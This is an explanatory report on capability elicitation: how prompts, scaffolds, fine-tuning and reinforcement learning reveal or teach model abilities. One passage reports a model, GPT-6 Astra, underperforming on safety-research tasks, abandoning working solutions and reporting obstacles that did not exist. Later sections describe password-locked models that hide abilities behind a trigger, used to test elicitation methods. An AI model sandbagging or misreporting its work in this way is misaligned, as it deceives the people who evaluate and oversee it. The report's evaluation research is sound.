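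Neither approach deals well with models and scaffolds that developers have made for each other. Claude models did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench Hard in Claude Code. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic may train its models inside that scaffold and adjust the scaffold to suit them, though they say they can't confirm this from their data. If so, testing every model in a common scaffold from elsewhere would put Claude at a disadvantage, and testing them all in Claude Code would favor Claude. Swapping either the model or the scaffold would show a large loss. Part of what the scaffold contributes would also be in the weights, where it would stay when the model ran without Claude Code.

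## Does extra context reveal an ability or supply it?

R made 70 repairs with the project's notes, up from 12 without them, and its weights were the same both times. It's still unclear whether R already had the ability to make the additional repairs or the notes supplied it.

Context can clarify which task the model should do, change how thoroughly the model does it, or supply knowledge that the task requires. R's notes might do all of these at once. If an instruction to reply with code raises R's score, that is evidence that R already had the ability. But notes that name the faulty function may raise the score by sparing R the work of finding the fault.

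### Getting a model to attempt the task

Harding and Sharadin think worked examples (questions with their correct answers) mainly get a model to attempt the right task. They connect this view with a Bayesian account, in which the prompt is evidence about what kind of text comes next. For example, a bug report might be followed by a discussion, a complaint or a fix, but a fix is much more likely if the prompt first shows three other bug reports that each end in working code.

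Step-by-step reasoning, which they think makes an attempt more likely to succeed, doesn't add outside knowledge either, because the model generates the steps itself.

Suppose again that R, given only the problem text, writes code for 30 of the 100 bugs, and that 40% of this code works. If Harding and Sharadin are right, the two techniques might have these effects:

| Prompt | Share attempted | Success rate when attempting | Bugs repaired |
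|---|---|---|---|
| Problem text alone | 30% | 40% | 12 |
| With worked examples | 100% | 40% | 40 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 60% | 18 |
| With both | 100% | 60% | 60 |

This assumes that the 70 bugs R didn't attempt at first are no harder than the others.

The evidence on worked examples is mixed. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which Min and colleagues replaced the answers in the examples with random ones. Performance didn't fall dramatically, which suggests the examples had mostly shown which task to do. But Wei and colleagues later found that larger models learn from examples with switched labels, such as film reviews with "positive" and "negative" swapped. A model that follows the swapped labels must have got the rule from the prompt.

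### The same work under two descriptions

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on coding tasks when they were presented as safety research. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI made two versions of each task with technically identical code, changing only the variable and function names, comments and documentation. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the version presented as safety research and about 16% in the version presented as research on AI capabilities. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

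Open refusals explain little of the difference. The gap was 6 percentage points overall and 5 without the refusals. It was still 4.7 after OpenAI also removed the runs in which Astra explicitly decided, in its written reasoning, to withhold help. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run with even a brief ethical doubt. This links the doubts to the gap but doesn't prove that they caused it, since the remaining runs may differ in other ways. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, according to *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a commentary by thezvi that quotes the study at length. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no evidence that Astra was strategically hiding its abilities.

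Both descriptions gave Astra the same technical information, so the 16% is better evidence than the 10% of what Astra can do. Even the 16% may be too low, because a third description might have led to more complete work.

The result is a problem for Harding and Sharadin's procedure, which sorts outputs into attempts and non-attempts, because some of Astra's runs were partly attempts. OpenAI's researchers had seen Astra abandon working solutions and report obstacles that didn't exist. An evaluator who discarded only open refusals would have kept these runs and still have underestimated Astra.

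Training can change effort, as a prompt can. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points while OpenAI was training Astra by reinforcement learning, in which a grader's scores determine how the weights change. When OpenAI subtracted the weight changes associated with one fine-tuning dataset from the finished model's weights, Astra did better on the safety versions and the gap disappeared. OpenAI could not establish from this what had caused the gap.

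### Translating from a grammar book

Kalamang, a language spoken in Indonesia, barely appears on the web, so models have had little chance to learn it in training. In 2024 Tanzer and colleagues introduced Machine Translation from One Book, a benchmark that gives a model a Kalamang grammar written for linguists, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, then tests it on translating new sentences to and from English. They concluded that models can learn to translate a new language from a grammar book in the prompt.

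To find out which parts of the book were responsible, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, split it into translated examples and grammatical explanations. They tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with each part on 100 sentences. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 using chrF++, which measures how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with the correct one, so even a useless translation can score a few points.

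| Added to the prompt | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Adding the explanations to the examples made no real difference to translation into English. It raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary. Across their prompts, the score rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, and the whole book covers more words than the examples alone. A much shorter prompt, averaging 800 tokens, contained a handful of similar sentences for each word to be translated. It scored 38.9 into Kalamang, better than the whole book.

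So worked examples don't always just show which task to do. Gemini knew it was supposed to translate, and the examples supplied the Kalamang.

Models can make some use of grammatical explanations. Aycock and colleagues also found that a list of grammatical features, such as rules of word order, helped Gemini tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025) tested models on artificial languages made by enciphering French or Latin, which let the researchers control the dictionary entries, grammar excerpts and translated examples separately. The models learned something from the explanations, but less as the grammar became more complex. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) used no natural language and instead gave models formal grammars to apply. Accuracy fell markedly with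 longer sentences and larger grammars. Typical errors were choosing the wrong word, inventing one, or leaving one untranslated.

Even when the prompt supplies the knowledge, the model has to be able to use it. Aycock and colleagues' results include a comparison much like putting a weaker model in R's tool loop. Given only the word list, Gemini scored 29.1 translating into Kalamang, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 13.6. A simple program that looked up each word in a dictionary, without a language model, scored 18.9. The dictionary was enough for a mediocre result, and Gemini's skill in choosing and arranging words added about 10 points.

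Developers can also train this skill. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to make better use of the dictionaries, grammars and examples they receive. A model trained this way could do better with the Kalamang book without having learned any more Kalamang. To find out what a model could do with a given document, an evaluator therefore has to test the model with that document, since a test without it reveals little about this skill.

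Kalamang is a good test of learning from context only if models did not learn it in training, and that is becoming less certain. *MiniMax-01* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, compares results with no book, half the book and all of it. Without the book, MiniMax's model scored lowest at translating into Kalamang, and the report suggests that the other models had probably seen Kalamang data in training. *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (2026) still describes the best models as unable to translate Kalamang unaided, but bases this on the 2024 scores. Measuring how much the book supplies to a current model would require a new test of that model without the book.

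### How a prompt can act like a change in weights

Dherin and colleagues showed that changing a network's weights can exactly reproduce the effect of a prompt on its output. Context and weights may therefore be less separate as places for knowledge than they have seemed so far.

Most language models are *transformers*, which consist of a stack of blocks. In each block, an *attention* layer combines information about the current token with information from earlier ones. A second part, the feed-forward network, processes the result, and its first step is to multiply it by a table of weights, W. Let a be the attention layer's output for a token when the context is missing, and a′ its output when the context is present. Both are lists of numbers. The argument then has four steps:

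1. With the context, the feed-forward network starts by computing Wa′. Without it, the network computes Wa.
2. We want a change ΔW that makes up for the missing context, so that (W + ΔW)a = Wa′.
3. Subtracting Wa from both sides gives ΔW a = W(a′ − a).
4. The smallest change that satisfies this equation is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is the list a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), because aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and the two cancel. The feed-forward network now starts from the same numbers as it would with the context, so its output is the same.

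W(a′ − a) is a single column and aᵀ is a single row. Their product is a table of *rank one*, the simplest kind of low-rank change. It has the same form as a LoRA adapter whose two tables are a single column and a single row.

The formula requires that a isn't all zeros. The simple version also assumes that the attention layer affects the rest of the block only through W. In real transformers, a *skip connection* also carries the attention layer's output past the feed-forward network, so the block needs a second correction that adds a′ − a to its output. In a network with many blocks, each block needs its own corrections. Dherin and colleagues checked this in a ten-layer transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships between numbers. The outputs with the context matched those with the changed weights to within about a millionth. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of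 In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the original result to every position in the text, to later blocks, and to blocks with the normalisation steps that real models use.

The main limitation is that ΔW depends on the token. Suppose W, a and a′ are single numbers, and W = 3. For one token, the context raises the attention output from 2 to 4, so the network should compute 3 × 4 = 12. To get 12 from 2 without the context, the weight has to be 6, so ΔW = 3. For another token, the context raises the output from 1 to 4. The result should again be 12, but getting 12 from 1 requires a weight of 12, so ΔW = 9, and no single ΔW works for both tokens.

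*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) gives a formula for the best compromise, the single change with the smallest total squared error over many tokens. In the example, this is an increase of 4.2, which gives 14.4 for the first token and 7.2 for the second, where both should be 12. Real networks use lists of thousands of numbers, which leaves much more room to fit many tokens at once. Dherin and colleagues calculated such a compromise for a one-layer transformer from up to 100 sample inputs. With more samples, its errors on new inputs came close to its errors on the samples. This is encouraging, but the task was again fitting simple functions, which is much easier than replacing a 100,000-token grammar book.

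The equivalence also doesn't by itself show that a network learns from its prompt. Dherin and colleagues point out that the formula holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. Such a network learns nothing useful from a grammar book, yet the book's effect on its output is still equivalent to a weight change. Their comparison with real fine-tuning is better evidence of learning. When they fine-tuned a network on the same examples they had put in its prompt, errors fell in a similar way, and the weight changes pointed in similar directions to those the formula gave for the prompt. They showed this only for simple functions.

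*Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) does the reverse, converting weight changes into what it calls steering prompts, with nearly identical accuracy and the original weights unchanged. These prompts are numbers added to the network's intermediate results, not text that a user could type, so they are closer to an adapter than to an ordinary prompt.

### Training a prompt into the weights

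Developers can also make the effect of a prompt permanent by *context distillation*, in which they train a model without the prompt to give the answers it would have given with it. Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026), in *SIEVE*, did this with the Kalamang materials and Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

1. A model splits the grammar and translated examples, about 50,000 tokens in all, into short pieces that each make sense alone.
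2. A model picks some pieces that go together, and another writes a practice question that requires them. Three real questions serve as patterns.
3. Qwen answers the question with those pieces in its prompt. The software records the probabilities of the 100 likeliest tokens at each point in the answer.
4. A copy of Qwen receives the question without the pieces. Training adjusts its weights until its probabilities are close to the recorded ones.

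The training minimises the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

Here p(y) is the original's probability of an output y with the pieces in the prompt, and q(y) is the copy's probability without them. The divergence is zero when the two give the same probabilities. It is about 0.19 if the original gives two possible words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the copy gives each 0.5.

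Besides Kalamang, Asawa and colleagues tested shop discounts and the rules for trading basketball players. With up to 16,000 practice questions, the trained copies roughly matched or exceeded the original model with the material in its prompt. The Kalamang comparison may slightly favor the trained copy, because the material exceeded Qwen's normal input limit, and extending that limit for the original model may have weakened it.

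Other ways of moving the same knowledge into weights have given mixed results. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned a small translation model for an hour on the book's example sentences. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but only 28.6 into English. Gemini scored 6 to 12 points lower when fine-tuned on the sentences than when given them in the prompt.

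### What the equivalence means for the weights criterion

A prompt's equivalence to a weight change does not show that the prompt makes a new model, because the two are equivalent only in their outputs. Dherin and colleagues call the weight change *implicit* because the computer never carries it out. R's file has the same hash before, during and after a prompt. And if an equivalent weight change were enough to make a new model, R would become a new model with every token, since the equivalent change differs from token to token.

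The weights criterion therefore still settles which model an evaluator tested. It can't settle whether the addition revealed an ability or supplied one, because both can happen with or without a change in weights:

| Effect of the addition | Through the prompt | Through the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Changes how much of its existing ability the model uses | Presenting Astra's tasks as capabilities research | Subtracting one dataset's effect from Astra |
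| Supplies missing knowledge | Giving Gemini translated Kalamang sentences | Training Qwen on the Kalamang materials |

Some additions are also hard to classify as context or weights. While a transformer reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token in a *key-value cache* so that it doesn't have to compute them again. According to Asawa and colleagues, the method in *Cartridges* (2025) compresses long documents into such a cache by training it on artificial conversations about them. The original weights stay fixed. Sun and colleagues exclude ordinary intermediate results from the model because they don't persist, but a trained cache can be saved and reused. By their test, it would probably count as part of the model, like an adapter, even though it replaces a document in the prompt.

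To find out what R's notes contributed, an evaluator could replace them with equally long notes from an unrelated project. These would have the same format and might also prompt R to write code, but would contain nothing about the bugs. Suppose R repairs 40 bugs with the unrelated notes and 70 with the right ones. The gain from 12 to 40 then didn't require information about this project, but the gain from 40 to 70 did. If the notes are confidential, people who download R's weights won't have them, so an official deciding on the release should rely more on the 40. If the notes are public, as the Kalamang grammar is, anyone can put them in the prompt, so the official should plan for the 70.

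## Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

Fine-tuning on 1,000 solved repairs raised R's score from 12 to 61. Harding and Sharadin count the fine-tuned model as a new model, but they treat its score as indirect evidence about R if the fine-tuning was very short compared with R's original training. They suggest a short fine-tune as a practical alternative to searching for the best prompt and settings. It is difficult to decide how short the fine-tuning must be for the score to count as evidence about R.

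### Small amounts of training can still teach

The computing power used in fine-tuning is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether an ability was taught or revealed, because even a small amount can teach a model something new. After an hour of fine-tuning on example sentences from a Kalamang grammar book, a small translation model translated into Kalamang as well as Gemini did when given the whole book. The model learned the Kalamang words from those sentences, and it needed so little training because it could already translate between other languages. A short fine-tune can also undo safety training, which mostly changes what a model attempts rather than what it can do.

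One could instead ask whether the same examples would be enough to train a network from random weights. The forum post *thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation* describes an ideal case of elicitation as one where the examples make the task clear to a person but are "wildly insufficient to train a model from random initialization". The post describes fine-tuning 4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 256 tweets to sort them into positive and negative cases using various codes. This was a clean case because 4o-mini was already known to be competent at the task. But meeting the condition doesn't rule out teaching, since the Kalamang sentences would also be far too few to train a translation model from random weights.

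Another option is to limit how much the training can store. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured how well models did when only a few of their weights could change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to 50% of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

For R, half the gap would be about 24 extra repairs. At 16 bits per weight, 100 weights can hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 characters of plain text. A guide to repairing software wouldn't fit in that space, so gaining those repairs by changing only 100 weights would be strong evidence that R's other weights already held most of the ability. But a new password would fit easily, and 10,000 weights could hold several pages of notes.

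### Measuring what a model learns in bits

The number of trained weights only limits how much a model can learn. *Excess description length* (EDL) is a measure of how much it did learn from the examples. It uses the model's *loss*, which is −log₂ p bits if the model gave the right answer probability p. The loss is 1 bit if p is 1/2 and 3 bits if p is 1/8, so a more surprising answer has a higher loss. The calculation in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* works as follows:

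1. Give the model a new example and record its loss before training on that example.
2. Update the weights using the example, then go on to the next one.
3. When training is over, measure the average loss on new test examples of the same kind.
4. Add up the recorded losses and subtract the final test loss once for each training example.

With n training examples,

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

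where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the update and L is the final test loss. Suppose there are four examples with losses of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the final test loss is 0.5 bits. Then

EDL = (3 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) − 4 × 0.5 = 5 − 2 = 3 bits

One way to understand the 3 bits is to imagine two people, Alice and Bob, with identical copies of the model. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob each answer using a code that is shorter for answers the model currently predicts as more likely, and both then train their copies on that answer. In total she sends 5 bits. Encoding four new answers of the same kind with the trained model would still take 2 bits, so the other 3 bits improved its predictions.

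The subtraction removes anything that doesn't help with new examples. If the answers are coin flips, the loss is about 1 bit per answer before training and still about 1 bit per new answer afterwards, so the EDL is about zero even if the model memorised every flip it trained on.

### How elicitation and teaching are supposed to differ

When a model already has an ability, a few examples can show it what to do and later ones add little, so EDL per example falls as the training set grows. If the model lacks the ability, EDL per example can rise at first, because early examples may be of little use until the model has seen enough others to find a pattern.

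In a made-up case, two models both start with a loss of 3 bits and end with a loss of 0.5 bits. The model that already has the ability has losses of 3 and 1 on its first two examples and 0.5 on every later one. The model that lacks it has losses of 3, 3, 2.5 and 1.5 on its first four examples and 0.5 after that. For simplicity, the final test loss is the loss the next training example would have had.

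| Training examples | EDL if the model has the ability | Per example | EDL if the model lacks it | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.38 | 8 | 1 |

An evaluator who compared the models' losses only before training and after eight examples would see no difference. The models differ in their total loss, which is 3 bits for one and 8 bits for the other, and in how that total accumulated.

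### Why one small total doesn't settle the matter

A total of 3 bits can also come from teaching. Suppose eight rules are equally likely and each gives a different answer to a certain question. An example with the right answer has a loss of 3 bits and shows which rule applies. After that, the model makes no more mistakes. The example might only clarify the task. For instance, "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all reasonable replies to "What is 2 + 2?", and one example is enough to show which kind the user wants. But the example might also show which of eight passwords opens a file, which the model had no way of knowing. The EDL is 3 bits in both cases.

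A new skill can also go almost unnoticed if it's rarely useful. A rule that saves 5 bits on 1% of inputs lowers the average loss by only 0.05 bits. If fine-tuning taught R to repair a rare but serious kind of security flaw, its EDL on ordinary bugs would hardly show it.

Stopping early can have the same effect. Some tasks require many separate pieces of knowledge. If there are 50 and each example contains one at random, the model needs about 225 examples on average to see them all. After 50 examples, it will typically have seen about 32. The total may still be small because the model can't yet handle most new cases. Evaluators therefore have to compare the total with how much the model improved. A small total is much better evidence of elicitation when the improvement is large.

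A model can learn an answer format, such as "The answer is X", from a few examples, so EDL per example may fall at first and rise only later, as the model learns the task itself. An evaluator who saw only the fall might conclude that the model already had the ability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* recommends scoring only the answer. For R, that could mean scoring only the corrected lines of code.

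The EDL total also depends on the training method. A higher learning rate, which makes each update larger, can change it even with the same model and examples. So an evaluator has to train both models the same way before comparing their totals. EDL measures improvement in prediction, but doesn't show whether that improvement comes from a general method, a shortcut or memorised facts.

### Experiments where researchers knew what the model had learned

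The proposed difference between elicitation and teaching is easiest to test when researchers control what a model knows. In one experiment, they taught a model to multiply and then trained it on a related task. Learning multiplication first reduced the information the model needed for the second task by a factor of about 10 to 100, and EDL per example followed the pattern for elicitation rather than teaching. When researchers shuffled the answers, EDL fell to nearly zero, as expected.

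*Bits That Count* reports the same difference across several model families and on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level. Often, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of the model's best performance.

These results are good evidence that EDL reflects what a model had learned before fine-tuning. They also suggest that prior learning is a matter of degree, because learning one related skill made the next much easier to learn. R may have already learned to find errors but not to write the fixes, in which case its EDL would probably fall between the two patterns.

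In the experiments, adapters also did worse than full fine-tuning once they had to store more than a certain amount of information per trained parameter. That limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. For an adapter with 65,536 trained parameters, this is roughly 650 to 6,500 bits for elicitation and more than 65,000 for teaching. Nobody has yet explained why the limits differ so much.

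### What a model can already reach

One can also look at what the model produces without further training. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's *accessible support* as the set of behaviours it can produce with limited resources, such as a limited number of tries. They call training *elicitation* when it makes behaviours in this set more likely, and *creation*, which this report calls teaching, when it adds behaviours to the set.

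The word "practically" is essential because, without a limit on resources, nearly everything would count as elicitation. Softmax gives every token some probability, so a language model has at least a tiny chance of writing almost any text, including a perfect repair for every bug.

A rare behaviour can still be well within reach. If a model succeeds with probability p on each of k independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

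1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 1% of tries has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. An evaluator who allows only one try would usually conclude that the model can't do the task.

Training can turn such rare successes into common ones. In many forms of reinforcement learning, the aim is to increase the average reward while keeping the model close to the original. A setting called β controls how strongly the training penalises moving away. The ideal result gives each output y the probability

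q(y) = p(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

where p(y) is its original probability, R(y) is its reward, and Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, and β = 0.2. The formula multiplies the weight of every right answer by e⁵, or about 148. If the model was originally right 1% of the time, the odds change from 1 : 99 to 148 : 99, so it's now right about 60% of the time.

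This sixtyfold increase involves no new behaviour, because the model could already produce every right answer it now gives, and the probabilities of those answers relative to each other are unchanged. The gain also depends on the model's initial success rate. With the same reward and the same β, a success rate of one in a million would rise only to about 0.015%, and a rate of zero would stay at zero. Real training only approximates this formula, but the calculation shows that a big jump in a score is poor evidence of a new ability.

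Other behaviours are hard to reach because they require a long series of unlikely steps. If a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it completes the proof once in 10 billion attempts. If a checker approves or rejects each step and the model has up to 50 tries per step, it gets past each step about 99.5% of the time and finishes the proof about 95% of the time, using at most 500 tries in all. Li and Liu consider training that relies on this kind of search closer to creation, because the search changes how the model arrives at its answers.

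They also argue that the answer depends on where the successful outputs came from, not on the name of the training method. Training on examples can pass on abilities the model lacked, and reinforcement learning can merely make existing ones more reliable. If R wrote the 1,000 repairs itself and someone kept the ones that passed the tests, the training mainly made R's own successes more common. If engineers or a stronger model wrote them, the repairs may contain techniques that R would almost never have used.

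Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support has no single agreed measure. It depends on the model, the sampling method, the grading method and the number of tries. A model with a 1% success rate has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries and a more than 99.9% chance in 1,000. An evaluator who allowed 10 tries might therefore say that training created the ability, while one who allowed 1,000 would say the model already had it.

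### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

The number of tries is central to a dispute about how developers train models to reason. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes several answers to a problem and a program checks them. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Reinforcement learning has produced new strategies in Go, and many researchers expected it to give language models new ways of reasoning too.

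*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the base models they started from, on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead at 128 tries.

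It may seem odd that training could raise one score and lower the other. Here is an invented case with two problems:

| | Success per try, problem 1 | Success per try, problem 2 | Average with 1 try | Average with 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

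A model given many tries can also reach the right answer by guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing finds the right answer at least once in 16 tries about 99% of the time. Yue and colleagues left multiple-choice questions out of their image problems, and in programming a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. For mathematics, they read the reasoning behind right answers to problems the models rarely solved. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

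Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. Each base model could solve nearly every competition problem that its trained version solved. The base model also gave the trained model's answers about as high a probability as its own most typical answers, but that comparison covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. Training had also made the answers less varied, but this didn't fully explain why the trained model fell behind the base model over many tries. It still fell behind when Yue and colleagues raised its temperature to restore the variety.

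By contrast, a distilled model, which learned from the written solutions of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, did better than its base model at every number of tries. This fits Li and Liu's point about where successful outputs come from, since here many of them came from another model.

### Why a falling score can hide new abilities

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that pass@256 could fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. In a typical set-up, the model tries each training problem eight times. If it succeeds once, its success rate is probably around 1/8, and the chance that it would fail 256 times in a row is

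(7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵

If a model solves a problem at least once in eight tries, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost perfect, so more training on it can hardly improve that score. The training still makes the model favour the solutions it already prefers, which can make it worse at other problems. Only problems the model fails in all eight tries leave much room for improvement.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, on the same set of problems 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average single-try score on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved.

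When the model was then trained only on problems where all eight tries had failed, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. So falling scores in earlier experiments don't prove that reinforcement learning can't extend a model's abilities.

It is less clear whether the extra successes count as new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 10,000. The base model may therefore have already been able to solve some of the newly solvable problems, but only very rarely. Chen and colleagues showed that training can go beyond what the base model achieves in 256 tries, but no experiment could show the same for unlimited tries, because the base model would eventually produce almost any text.

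A theoretical result by Wu and Choi has the same problem. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes it, standard training of this kind can't produce an output whose original probability was exactly zero. This rules out almost nothing for a network that gives every token some probability. In practice, a model can learn only from successes that occur during training, and very unlikely ones may never occur.

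*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes using a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, to take a model beyond what its base model can do. ProRL, by Liu and colleagues, tested longer training and found lasting improvements on some difficult programming tasks and on tasks unlike those used in training, but no lasting improvement on others. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, results often conflict because some base models were already better suited to the task than others.

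### Evidence from inside the network

Counting successes can't show whether a model has acquired a new mechanism or uses an old one more often, so some researchers have looked inside the networks. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognisable in the text. Most of the features that training strengthened already existed in the base model, but 13 had scores for involvement in reasoning that were statistically indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. The study interprets these as reasoning behaviours that training built from scratch. However, a feature with a score near zero could already have existed without playing a noticeable part in reasoning.

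*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found less internal change when it examined how models represent errors in arithmetic reasoning. It concluded that training improved the models' behaviour by changing the final output probabilities, without reshaping those representations. The two findings are compatible because one concerns a small group of features and the other concerns the representation of one kind of error.

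*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an explanation for much of the disagreement. Its experiments indicate that models keep relying on the base model's features throughout training, so they improve mostly on easy problems. They can also learn to solve hard problems they couldn't solve before, but they forget some easy ones in the process. Where training has been heavy, this forgetting hides the gains, but on unfamiliar tasks, where models forget little, pass@k can rise.

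Together, these results suggest that this kind of training mostly makes existing successes more reliable, but can also make some very rare ones frequent enough to be useful in practice. They don't establish the limits of such training. Yue and colleagues used models with at most 32 billion weights and left open whether models trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model. They also suggested that models might need to act in an environment over many steps to gain truly new experience, which solving self-contained problems one at a time doesn't provide.

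### Choices that no measurement can make

Each way of separating elicitation from teaching requires a decision that the data don't supply:

| Evidence | What the evaluator has to choose |
|---|---|
| Little computing power | The largest share of the original training that counts as little |
| Few trained weights | How many weights may change, and how much of the gap they have to recover |
| Excess description length | The training method, the test examples, the parts of the answer to score, and how many bits are too many for elicitation |
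| Success over repeated tries | The number of tries, the sampling settings and the grader |
| New internal features | How weak a feature has to be to count as absent |

These choices matter less when the result is lopsided. Suppose the evaluator gives the original R 100 tries at each of the 61 bugs that the fine-tuned version repaired. If R repairs 57 of them at least once, the fine-tuning mostly made rare successes common, and a somewhat different number of tries would hardly change that conclusion. If R repairs only 15, the training examples may have taught it something, or R may need more than 100 tries. R could also be hiding the ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes models trained to do this unless the prompt contains a password.

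The evaluator could then fine-tune R on R's own successful repairs of other bugs. If R also reached about 61 this way, the solutions written by people weren't necessary. If R reached only 25, those solutions probably contributed knowledge or techniques that R rarely used by itself.

The right number of tries depends partly on how easily the user can recognise a success. A programmer with a good test suite can let R try a repair 1,000 times and keep one that passes, so even a success rate of 0.5% is useful. Someone who needs a week in a laboratory to test each answer can't do that, so fine-tuning that raises the success rate from 0.5% to 60% makes the task practical for them for the first time, even if the original model could already produce every successful answer.

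## How can tests for hidden abilities be checked?

R repaired 12 bugs before fine-tuning and 61 afterwards. An evaluator can use repeated tries or excess description length to estimate how much of this gain came from ability R already had, but nobody can check the estimate because R's true ability before fine-tuning is unknown. A failed attempt to bring out an ability is just as hard to interpret, because R may lack the ability or the method may be too weak.

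Researchers therefore try out their methods on models whose hidden abilities they know, because they hid those abilities themselves.

### Locking an ability behind a password

A *password-locked model* performs well only when its prompt contains a certain trigger. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced the technique in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). For programming, they made a locked model in three steps:

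1. They collected good solutions from a version of Deepseek-7B-Coder, a model with about 7 billion weights.
2. They collected poor solutions from Pythia-1B, a much smaller model.
3. They fine-tuned Deepseek-7B-Coder to give good solutions when the prompt contained the password and poor ones when it didn't.

The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most prompts paired with poor solutions contained some other sentence, so that the model would learn to respond only to the password.

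The password doesn't help anyone solve the problems, so the score with it shows an ability that the model already has. The score without it is what an unsuspecting evaluator would see. Researchers try to close the gap without using the password, and often report

share recovered = (score after − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

Suppose a locked model scores 5 without the password and 65 with it, and fine-tuning raises its score without the password to 60. The fine-tuning has recovered 55 of the 60 hidden points, or 92%.

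### Why the test also needs a control

A method that simply taught the task would also get a high score on a locked model. A good test for hidden abilities therefore has to meet two requirements. It must recover the ability in a locked model, and it must not create the ability in a control model that never had it. Here are three hypothetical methods:

| Method | Locked model | Control | Interpretation |
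|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 → 60 | 5 → 12 | Mostly reveals the ability |
| B | 5 → 60 | 5 → 55 | May be teaching the ability |
| C | 5 → 12 | 5 → 12 | Misses the ability |

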